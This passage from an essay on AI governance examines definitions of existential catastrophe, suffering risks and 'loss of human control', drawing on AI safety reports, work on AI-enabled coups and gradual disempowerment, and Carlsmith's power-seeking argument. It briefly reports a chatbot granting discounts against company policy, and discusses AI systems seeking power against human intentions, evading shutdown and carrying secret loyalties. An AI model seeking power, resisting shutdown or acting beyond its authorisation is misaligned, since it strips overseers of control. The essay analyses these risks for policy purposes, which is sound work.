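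These verdicts also create problems for broader definitions of existential catastrophe. One example is the expected-value definition with the threshold set at 90 percent of what extinction would lose. If someone values the future at −50, extinction loses −50, which is a gain of 50, and the threshold is −45. An event that changes nothing loses 0, which is above the threshold, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction loses −50, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't count.

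Greaves acknowledges that anyone with such views therefore needs a benchmark other than extinction. For people who object to humanity's treatment of animals, she suggests counting only the value of the human lives that extinction would prevent, which is 90 in this example. She also expects that most people who don't mind extinction would still regard some other standard cases, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, as catastrophes.

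### Suffering risks

People with suffering-focused views tend to worry less about an empty world than about a crowded and miserable one. They call this danger suffering risk, or s-risk. Althaus and Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" is relative to the future suffering that people should expect and could influence. Sotala and Gloor instead require severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Baumann also makes the comparison with past suffering.

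The two benchmarks can give different answers. Suppose the future will probably contain a million times as much suffering as Earth's whole history, and some event would add a further thousand times the historical amount. That addition is vast compared with the past, but it increases the suffering expected in the future by only 0.1 percent.

Neither definition requires the future to be bad overall. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones, or ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. This future might be wonderful on the total view, but they still count the event as an s-risk, though not as an existential risk. The wording is fairly descriptive, since people can agree that an enormous number of beings would suffer without agreeing on whether the happiness makes up for it.

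Sotala and Gloor claim that nearly all plausible value systems would want to avoid s-risks, and support this by distinguishing three outcomes. In the mildest, a small fraction of a huge population suffers terribly. In a worse one, miserable lives outnumber happy lives at some point. In the worst, miserable lives outnumber happy ones across all of history. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, would always want to avoid the worst outcome but might accept either of the others in exchange for more happiness elsewhere or later. So there is wide agreement that s-risks are bad, other things being equal, but much less on what people should give up to avoid them.

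Sotala and Gloor compare the idea that some outcomes are worse than extinction with the way people judge their own lives. In one study of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most said that being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that people might feel differently once they were in that condition. The comparison still shows that it is not eccentric to prefer non-existence to some kinds of life. It is weaker support for a judgment about a whole civilization, because a patient can refuse treatment for herself, but nobody can ask the inhabitants of a future civilization what they would prefer.

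Factory farming is the usual precedent for an s-risk. Baumann argues that it came from new technology and economic incentives, and that hardly anyone involved wanted animals to suffer. AI could lead to suffering in a similar way. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour efficiently, so a superintelligent AI that didn't care about suffering might build huge numbers of worker robots or programs that feel it. Researchers call these programs suffering subroutines. Bostrom has described "mind crime", in which an AI simulates people in enough detail for them to be conscious, experiments on them and then deletes them. Other scenarios involve deliberate cruelty, either from sadism or because one side in a conflict threatens to torture simulated minds unless the other side gives way.

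All the AI scenarios depend on whether software can suffer. As Baumann acknowledges, nobody has a reliable test for this, particularly for systems very different from human brains. A government could agree that vast suffering would be a catastrophe but deny that anything in its data centres was suffering.

### When preventing extinction raises the risk of suffering

If humanity dies out, it will not settle other planets or fill them with farms, prisons or simulated minds. Anything that prevents extinction therefore makes very bad futures more likely as well as very good ones. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures, a few of which are utopias and some of which contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more weight someone gives to suffering, the less they will want to prevent extinction.

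Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and that 5 percent of the futures in which it survives contain astronomical suffering. The chance of astronomical suffering is then 0.80 × 0.05, or 4 percent. A network of disaster shelters that raised the chance of survival to 90 percent and changed nothing else would raise the chance of astronomical suffering to 4.5 percent. The shelters might do more harm than that, since Althaus and Gloor suggest that a civilization rebuilt by survivors could have worse values and more dangerous arms races than the present one.

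In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018), Gloor tried to estimate the size of this effect for biological and nuclear disasters. He thought civilization would probably recover from most of them, so preventing them all would make space settlement only 10 to 20 percent more likely. Prevention would also make the world more stable, which would lower s-risks. He tentatively concluded that the extra settlement mattered more than the added stability, and that reducing these extinction risks was unpromising and possibly harmful from a suffering-focused standpoint. He acknowledged the uncertainty, and the estimate rests largely on his conversations with other researchers.

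AI is different because an AI that killed everyone might go on to settle space, in which case human extinction would not remove the risk of suffering. Gloor therefore thought that AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, was probably good by suffering-focused standards too. He worried most about a near miss, in which an AI that almost shares human values creates a great many minds and gets something important wrong. An AI with goals unrelated to human values may have little reason to create minds. Sotala and Gloor give the example of an AI that cares only about humans and is indifferent to the suffering of every other mind, including its own subroutines.

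The usual reply is that many measures reduce both kinds of risk. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, lists risk factors, including escalating conflicts, fanaticism, and powerful people with sadistic or vengeful tendencies, that can make several kinds of disaster more likely. In the example above, a treaty that raised the chance of survival to 90 percent and cut the share of terrible futures from 5 to 4 percent would lower the chance of astronomical suffering to 3.6 percent. Ajantaival adds that reducing s-risks improves the average outcome of survival, which is good both for people who want to make survival more likely and for people who don't.

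This is a good argument for choosing policies with care. Governments could agree to slow an AI arms race without first settling how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. But it doesn't make "prevent extinction" a value-neutral goal, because some measures, such as the shelters, may reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of severe suffering. Knutsson would generally limit extinction prevention to measures that do not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. His reasons concern consent as well as the amount of suffering. The people who suffer in a terrible future will not have agreed to the gamble, and they will probably not be the people who would have enjoyed a good one. A total utilitarian would reject this limit whenever the expected happiness was large enough.

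### Who counts as humanity

Researchers on existential risk often use a wider term than "human", although the phrase "every human dies" seems to leave little room for argument. Greaves's extinction-based definition refers to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", so if an AI killed everyone alive and was itself intelligent and sentient, such life would not have gone extinct.

Greaves writes that, from an impartial point of view, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe, provided that the AI has the properties that made humans special. Even an AI that felt nothing might be acceptable if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. "Impartial" here means giving no special concern to one's own species. That is a moral position, and parents who want their grandchildren to inherit the Earth can reject it without being mistaken about what sentience is.

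The organisers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, faced this problem in March 2025 during the site's *Existential Choices Debate Week*. They asked whether it was better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. In a footnote to the *Discussion Thread*, they defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the value they expected from the future was in worlds where digital minds flourished.

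One participant objected that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the question, because if AI took over and every biological human died, that would not count as extinction as long as the AI continued to exist. This participant ignored the footnote and voted on the ordinary meaning. Another accepted the definition and concluded that most of the danger from AI, including many scenarios in which all humans die, belonged on the other side of the debate, which left future wars as the main extinction risk. The two were considering much the same possible events, but the definition each used determined whether AI counted as a leading or minor cause of extinction.

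To fix the problem, an organiser proposed counting worlds with morally valuable digital minds as survival, and worlds where an AI without consciousness or moral value replaced humanity as extinction. A participant replied that this put judgments about moral value into the question itself. People who believe in objective moral facts might accept that, but others could disagree indefinitely about what counted as extinction. The participant also asked whether the deaths of eight billion people would no longer count as extinction if some small component of the AI had a little moral value.

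The people in this dispute belonged to one small movement, spoke the same language and had read many of the same books, whereas governments have much less in common. Inspectors could apply a treaty that referred to *Homo sapiens* without a theory of consciousness, because they would only need to count living humans. But adopting that wording would mean taking a side against anyone who would regard sentient AI successors as humanity's heirs.

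Leaving other beings out of the definition is also a value judgment. Knutsson asks why the extinction of *Homo sapiens* should matter more in itself than the extinction of a species of plant or insect. If the reason is humans' greater intelligence, he argues, then more intelligent people would seemingly matter more than other people, and a more intelligent species would matter more than humanity. Greaves instead relies on humans' unusually high capacity for well-being and their ability to create technology that lets far more individuals live well. This avoids ranking people by intelligence, but it gives an AI with an even greater capacity for well-being a stronger claim than humanity's.

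### What agreement about killing can support

An obvious reply is that hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, and nearly all of those who do oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if it happens because people choose not to have children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmentalist group with the motto "May we live long and die out", holds the same position. Gloor writes that people with suffering-focused values should not increase extinction risk and should look for more cooperative ways to prevent suffering. A few radical environmentalists have called for killing everyone, but a treaty would not require their agreement.

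Consider a superintelligent AI that kills every human with drones and engineered diseases. On a person-affecting view, this is horrific because of the pain, the terror and the eight billion lives cut short. A total utilitarian would also count the much larger loss of everyone who would have lived later. Benatar could regard the empty world as an improvement on the present one and still condemn the killing. Knutsson would treat it like any other mass killing, and as worse than smaller ones because more people die. None of them would want to build the AI, though they disagree about much else.

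This preserves neutrality in sense (c), agreement among the people whose agreement matters, for the single claim that it would be terrible for AI to kill everyone against their will. It doesn't preserve neutrality in sense (b), because each of these people relies on a value to reach that conclusion. It is also hard to tell from philosophers' writings how few people dissent. One participant in the forum debate expected preventing extinction to attract a far broader coalition than making the future large and wonderful, and Gloor had the impression that studying population ethics makes more people averse to extinction, but both are informed guesses.

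The agreement is also narrower than the claim that extinction is the worst thing that could happen. It does not cover the peaceful decline by 2150 or a gradual, freely chosen handover to AI successors. It also does not settle how much worse extinction is than a disaster that leaves survivors.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first removes a 1 percent chance that everyone dies, which saves an expected 80 million of the people now alive. The second removes a 2 percent chance of a disaster that kills 80 percent of people, after which civilization recovers. It saves an expected 128 million (0.02 × 0.8 × 8 billion). A government with a person-affecting view would choose the second. One that accepted the total view and Sagan's estimate would choose the first, because a 1 percent chance of losing 500 trillion future lives is an expected loss of five trillion.

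## Whose control is meant by loss of human control

Many people who work on AI risk also want to prevent a loss of human control, even one that everyone might survive. Loss of control is harder to test for than extinction. "Human" could refer to humanity as a whole, the citizens of one country, the company that built the system, or whoever can turn it off. These groups often want different things, and an AI system can be under firm human control while most humans have no influence over it.

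### Outside of anyone's control

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, described loss of control as AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes this wording in a survey of what the term means to different researchers. The Singapore Consensus uses nearly the same words, with "human control" in place of "anyone's control". Under both wordings, having one human in charge seems to be enough to avoid loss of control. If a criminal gang steals a model and uses it to empty bank accounts, that is a disaster but not a loss of control in this sense, because the gang controls the model.

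The definition does fairly well on senses (a) and (d). It contains no evaluative words, and an investigator could test whether anyone can still stop or redirect a system. But it doesn't mention harm, so an unstoppable AI would qualify even if it only wrote harmless poems.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, add a scale of harm. They reviewed existing definitions and found that researchers disagree about how intelligent the AI has to be, whether losing oversight is the same as losing control, and whether people could ever get control back. They found no usable definition in other industries either. In car safety, loss of control can mean a vehicle swerving off the driver's intended path, and in nuclear regulation it can mean a missing radioactive source. They therefore rate events by severity (how many people an event affects,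 and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A "deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy to place twelve scenarios from the literature on this scale. They took the line between a deviation and something worse from an economic threshold in the US government's national risk assessment. Money makes very different events comparable, but choosing it is a value judgment about which losses matter. A coup that ended elections without reducing output would rank very low. They also excluded human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". That is reasonable in a guide for officials who need something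 usable now, but it leaves out a harm that would be especially hard to express in money.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who warn about losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably. Winning the lottery doesn't count, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating, and neither does making the sun rise, because it will rise anyway. The definition concerns what people can achieve, which may or may not require controlling a machine.

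Whoever sets a goal needs four things to be in control. Their example of heating an office to within two degrees of 20°C can illustrate all four with a few added details.

- Goal-setting: the manager must be able to choose a temperature and change it later.
- A control loop: something has to sense the temperature, decide what to do about it and act, over and over again. A thermostat wired to a heater does this.
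- Requisite variety: the system needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A heater that can cope with October but not January lacks it.
- Goal alignment: the people and devices involved must not work against each other. If the finance department caps the gas bill, the office may get cold even though the heater works.

Each condition can fail without an AI taking over anything. Chin and colleagues mention recommendation algorithms that radicalise users, biased facial recognition that misinforms the police, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy. They also describe courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where people lose control but no AI gains it. Such losses don't require anything close to superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues think they have been possible for a long time.

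They conclude that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In another of their examples, a delivery company sets the routes and a driver decides how to handle the truck. If the company hands route planning to software, its dispatcher loses control of the routes, while the company may gain control over delivery times. One therefore cannot say whether humans lost control without specifying which humans, and control of what.

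This definition is also descriptive, but it is harder to apply. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what counts as plausible and reliable. Someone who wants little will therefore be in control more easily than someone ambitious, and a government could increase its subjects' control, as defined here, by teaching them to want less. The goal-setting condition partly guards against this, since people who cannot imagine other goals have lost part of their ability to set them. But an assessor would still have to decide whether a contented villager had chosen a modest life or had never had the chance to want another, and assessors with different politics would often disagree.

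### An obedient AI and a ruling council

Imagine a country of ten million people in which a council of twelve has taken power with the help of an AI system. The system does the work of the police, the courts and the tax office. It obeys every order from the council, and the council can switch it off at any time. There are no more elections, and nobody outside the council has any say in public affairs.

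On the International AI Safety Report's definition, nothing has gone wrong. Twelve people control the system, and "anyone" requires only one.

Stix and colleagues' scale probably doesn't apply either, because the definitions they build on concern humans losing the ability to direct or interrupt an AI, and the council can do both. An assessor who scored the case anyway would rate its persistence as high, since nobody outside the council can reverse it. The severity rating would depend on the measure, because almost ten million people have suffered a serious loss, but the economic impact could be zero, or even positive if the AI manages the economy well.

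Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the assessor must first pick a person whose control to assess. A baker who wants a lower tax on flour, for example, can still set herself that goal, but her control loop is broken because she gets her news from the council's system and has no vote or representative. A strike or a march might once have given her leverage, but the council no longer needs her labour and has more drones than she has supporters, so she lacks requisite variety. The tax office also serves the council's goals rather than hers. She has lost control of public policy, though she still decides what to bake. The same is true of the other 9,999,987 people outside the council, while its twelve members have more control than before.

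Suppose the AI then stops obeying the council but keeps all its policies in place. On the "anyone's control" definition, humans lose control at this point, though the baker might not notice.

A definition can leave out the council without approving of it. Researchers commonly divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, and put loss of control under misalignment, so they may discuss dictators under another heading. But a treaty that covered only loss of control would not limit the council, and neither would the diplomatic phrase "always under human control". Some governments may find such wording easy to sign for that reason.

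Researchers have also studied how such a council might come to power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that people who seize or hold power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, the plotters need far fewer willing people. The essay describes three dangers, in all of which the AI can do exactly what somebody wants: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties inserted during development, and a small group having exclusive access to the best AI for weapons, hacking and strategy.

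Measures against a rogue AI can therefore make a coup easier. A military AI that refuses illegal orders would hinder plotters, but it would also sometimes disobey the humans in charge of it. A single, heavily guarded national project would make it harder for a model to escape or for spies to steal it, but it would also concentrate access among a few people. People who agree on the probabilities may still weigh tyranny against extinction differently, as they may when considering a world government that could stop bioweapon attacks.

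The same issue comes up in ordinary safety engineering. Barrett and colleagues use a method that treats a system as safe as long as a controller keeps it within set constraints. The analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent, which can include authoritarian control as well as extinction. Their example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The method can find ways the agency might lose control of its agents, but the analysis starts from someone's list of losses, and the agency would probably list different losses than a dissident would.

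### Disempowerment and the normal level of influence

The term "disempowerment" focuses on people's influence rather than the machine's behaviour. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three forms. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future.

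These can happen separately. An AI that enforces a curfew dominates people. An AI that wrecks the power grid and then does nothing else incapacitates people without ruling them. An AI that runs the world economy and makes everyone rich, but ignores their opinions, disenfranchises them while giving them more of most things they want. Disenfranchisement is the hardest of the three to call a catastrophe without a value judgment, because the people affected may be comfortable. The baker's situation doesn't fit neatly under any of the three, because the people who dominate her are human and use the AI to do it.

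Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs writers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. A firm that keeps slow human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms can ignore its voters, who then find it harder to regulate the firms. Eventually people are, in a phrase that Chin and colleagues quote, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

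Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If a family's income doubles while AI systems come to control 99 percent of all wealth, the family has lost influence relative to the AIs but can buy more than before. Whether this is a loss for the family depends on how much having a say matters in addition to having a good income.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that any of this is happening quickly. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that five or ten years ago, people who expected AI to take over society's institutions would have predicted that today's systems would cause far more joblessness and disempowerment than they have. This is evidence about how fast the process is moving, not where it ends. Ball accepts that he could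 be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones.

Measuring disempowerment also requires a baseline, and many people have very little influence now. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 0 to 1, citizens of a democracy have 0.50 influence over how they are governed and subjects of a dictatorship have 0.05. AI-run institutions then reduce both to 0.04. If the baseline is present influence, the democracy's citizens have lost 92 percent and the dictatorship's subjects only 20 percent, so by this measure most of the catastrophe is in the democracy. The baseline could instead be a minimum that everyone ought to have, say 0.30. The dictatorship's subjects would then count as disempowered before AI arrived, which gives the dictator a reason to reject the definition. A drafter who wants the dictator's signature will measure from the present, which treats the existing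 distribution of power as normal.

A drafter could also consider humanity as a whole. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", in finance, politics or science. Most people already don't understand finance, but some do, and Harari fears that nobody will. This baseline avoids judging how any country distributes power, but it has the same gap as "anyone's control", because twelve well-informed council members would satisfy it.

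A more radical objection is that people cannot lose control they never had. Chin and colleagues discuss two theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the disagreement is partly about framing, because they use "control" to mean understanding a system and intervening in ways that reliably produce a desired result. That seems right, since a finance minister cannot dictate what shoppers do, but she can raise the tax on cigarettes and expect them to smoke less.

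### Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Even if everyone agreed that people had been permanently disempowered, they could disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this step unusually visible in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He breaks his argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The first five are forecasts for the period up to 2070:

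- people become able to build AI that is capable enough to be dangerous (65 percent);
- they have strong incentives to build it (80 percent);
- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40 percent);
- some of the systems seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended (65 percent);
- this permanently disempowers nearly all humans (40 percent).

Carlsmith gives a 95 percent probability to the sixth premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the first five probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 5.4 percent, and including the sixth reduces this to about 5.1 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Someone who accepted all five forecasts but gave the sixth premise 30 percent would get 1.6 percent.

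The sixth premise depends partly on what the AI systems would do with their power. But Carlsmith understands an existential catastrophe as something that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization, so even a perfect forecast of what the AIs would do could not establish the premise without a judgment about how good that future would be. His 95 percent estimate also concerns AI systems that take power against people's intentions, so it doesn't automatically apply to a benevolent AI that people deliberately put in charge.

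Some people regard rule by a benevolent AI as tolerable. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expects humanity to be permanently disempowered under an AI that he hopes will be kind. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was "still much better" than everyone dying. Teslo adds that many people in San Francisco see giving control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. This is only an impression, since Teslo had lived there for three weeks. But it suggests that at least some people in the industry would question Carlsmith's sixth premise if the AI were kind.

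The disagreement is about whether control matters in itself. Barrett and colleagues cite one researcher, Gomez, who treats losing control over an AI as a psychological harm that people should prevent regardless of its other consequences. Safety researchers more commonly treat loss of control as a hazard, which is bad because of what may follow. The two views differ on a kind and competent AI ruler, which has already harmed its subjects on the first view but may never harm them on the second.

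The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions the assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI systems might be wrong too. The objection is most serious if AI systems have interests of their own. Another philosopher, Vacek, replied that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. Chin and colleagues avoid the problem by not requiring control over AI, since people might keep control of the things they care about, such as their food supply, without controlling AI. Nyholm's distinction also applies to the council, whose perfect control over its AI gives it control over ten million people.

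### Delegation and the authority to stop a system

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much control people should give up voluntarily. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported from unnamed sources that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, people should mostly stop driving, and that the same will be true of other decisions. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who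 leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Castro. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that more efficient decisions by a central authority would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

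Amodei, Wang and Altman all publicly reject government by AI, and all work for companies that sell systems that make decisions for people. They have not said where a task ends and government begins. A health ministry might let an AI design cancer drugs, then choose which drugs to test, and later divide the research budget between cancer and malaria. Designing drugs is a task and dividing the budget is politics, but people will disagree about which of these choosing drugs to test is. Amodei once described something much closer to dividing the budget than to designing a drug, a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values.

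It is also unclear whether a voluntary handover counts as losing control. A libertarian might say that people exercise control by choosing a delegate, provided they can dismiss the delegate later. But they can lose that power without anyone taking it away. If the ministry's staff forget how to set a budget, their legal right to overrule the AI will be of little use. The International AI Safety Report counts such cases as "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Others object even to a handover that everyone has agreed to. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis and said that God had given humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". If dominion is a gift from God, people may not be entitled to give it away, even by majority vote.

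In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from his Harvard lecture, Ball (2026) uses the title phrase for the industry's expectation that AI will take over the running of institutions. He told the audience that people expect this because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good, and that he despises it. He also told Mills that some people in AI safety circles do think it is good. If he is right, even the people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe disagree about whether this outcome would be one.

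Putting humans in charge leaves open which humans are in charge. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its rules, described in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis 2026), forbid models to resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or to hide information from human auditors. A model working on its own has an agreed stopping point and may not continue past it without new authorisation. The code ranks first, the policies of organisations that build products on the models second, and users' preferences third. Microsoft does not yet train its models on the draft, but plans to use a revised version from 2027.

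A rule against resisting shutdown needs some account of who may order one, since a hospital can't let any visitor switch off the system that schedules its operations. The night nurse, the hospital's IT manager and a Microsoft engineer are all human, and they may disagree about whether to stop it. Whose instructions rank higher also matters between countries. If a foreign health ministry built a service on one of these models, the ministry's policies would rank below a code written by an American company. Hennis notes that this ranking doesn't change anyone's legal obligations. But a model that follows the code will fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code, so it could refuse a lawful order from the ministry and still be under human control, because Microsoft's staff are human too.

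## Agreement on a rule without agreement on the reasons

A health ministry and a software company can agree that somebody must be able to switch off an AI system, even if they disagree about who that should be and why it matters. People who see catastrophe avoidance as common ground can use this kind of agreement to defend their view. They can admit that "catastrophe", "control" and "safe" contain value judgments, and that governments make those judgments differently, while still expecting governments to agree on what everyone has to do. This defence relies on agreement, sense (c), rather than on neutral wording. It is weakest in application, sense (d), because the parties may discover only in a particular case that they meant different things.

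### How courts decide cases without a theory

Cass Sunstein developed the idea of incompletely theorized agreement to explain how judges on the same court decide cases even though they often disagree about what the law is for. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argues that they agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, and offer no more theory than the case requires. If they disagree about an abstract principle, they look for agreement on something more particular.

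Suppose three judges hear a claim against a factory whose solvent leaked into a neighbour's well. One wants companies to pay for the harm they cause so that they take more care. Another thinks wrongdoers owe their victims compensation, whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour. The third distrusts both theories and follows earlier decisions. All three can sign an opinion holding that a factory must pay for damage that results from skipping a routine tank inspection. That principle applies beyond this one factory, but it is much narrower than a theory of justice.

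Legislators can also agree to protect a rare frog without agreeing on why, because the statute only has to name the species. Some vote for it because they think every species has value in itself, others because the frog might yield a drug, and others because the wetland attracts tourists.

The practice saves time and makes losing more bearable, since a judge can lose a case without the court rejecting her whole philosophy. Sunstein considers it an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect. But he doesn't think judges should always avoid theory. They can agree on an unjust result that a broader theory might have exposed as unjust. A court that decides one case at a time on narrow grounds may also treat similar people differently without noticing.

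Sunstein's later essay *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) separates two kinds of agreement. People can agree on an abstract formula, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about what it requires, or agree on a particular practice while disagreeing about the principle behind it. The first kind helps people write a constitution, and the second helps them live under it. A constitution can leave "freedom of speech" undefined because courts will later decide what it covers. Rival states that sign up to "human control of AI" usually have no court that all of them will obey, so they have much more reason to agree on particular practices.

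### Overlapping consensus and truce

The philosopher John Rawls wanted a stronger kind of agreement, an overlapping consensus, in which people with incompatible religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons found in their own doctrine. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) gives the example of a believer whose faith teaches toleration, a liberal who follows Kant or Mill, and a third person who has no wider doctrine but finds the political principles convincing by themselves. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems that people can derive from different premises.

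Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, or truce, typically a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Each state keeps its word because breaking the treaty would do it more harm than good, partly by damaging its reputation, but would pursue its goals at the other's expense if circumstances changed. A truce therefore lasts only while neither side becomes strong enough to gain by breaking it. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would end once either side was dominant.

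An incompletely theorized agreement can be of either of Rawls's types, because Sunstein's term describes what the parties leave unsaid and Rawls's distinction concerns why they keep to what they agreed. Two governments that sign the same treaty may have different reasons for keeping to it, and nobody can identify those reasons by reading the text.

Rawls was thinking of constitutional democracies, whose citizens share a political culture built up over centuries. The philosopher Charles Taylor extended the idea to countries and civilizations. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, Taylor (1996) suggests that a genuine world consensus on human rights would mean agreeing on norms of behaviour while each group justified them from its own view of God or human nature. In *A World Consensus on Human Rights?*, a version of the argument published in *Dissent*, he adds that the parties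 would be content to live with these differences.

The usual precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who took part in its creation, said the framers could "agree about the rights, but on condition no one asks us why" (quoted in Blumenson 2024, *Why Human Rights?*). In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires on the philosophical basis of human rights to thinkers, politicians and institutions around the world, and received about sixty replies. The commission responsible for the Declaration voted 8 to 4 against using the resulting report or circulating it to member states.

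Most of the commission's members apparently did not know about the survey and reacted with confusion and even anger, according to The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), so it would be a mistake to treat that vote as a wise decision to avoid philosophy. Still, they finished the Declaration without settling its foundations. The British poet Herbert Read, who replied to UNESCO's survey, doubted that rights and freedoms existed on a universal scale and wrote that the words could not pass between countries without ambiguity. The Declaration never had to overcome that problem in the way an AI treaty would, because it did not involve laboratory inspections.

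Rival states may need only a truce. The political philosopher John Gray thinks Rawls's hope for a consensus on justice is an illusion, because people's values conflict over justice as much as over anything else. But as Ferrara explains in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, Gray also accepts that some goods are preconditions for any worthwhile life. Being alive is an obvious candidate.

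Truces can also survive some changes in power. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agreement is worth 10 units a year to a government, and that breaking it would bring a one-time gain of 50 but end all cooperation. Ignoring discounting, the government does better to keep the agreement if it expects more than five further years of cooperation. If it grows stronger and the gain from cheating rises to 150, it has to expect more than fifteen. The truce is then weaker, but it may still hold. It would fail if a government believed that cheating could win it permanent military dominance, which might be worth more than any number of years of cooperation. Some governments may come to believe that AI could give them such dominance.

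### From AI researchers to rival states

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where some researchers worked on present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others on dangers from much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas worried that politicians would treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups. They proposed that the two camps set aside their theoretical disagreements where these looked intractable and a shared practical problem was urgent.

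They suggested four subjects for such agreements: how to publish research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protecting citizens from hidden manipulation by companies or authorities. On the last subject, a researcher who worries about present harms might want to restrain companies that profit from personal data. One who worries about the distant future might fear that a single generation could use the same techniques to make its own values permanent. Both would support a law requiring transparency.

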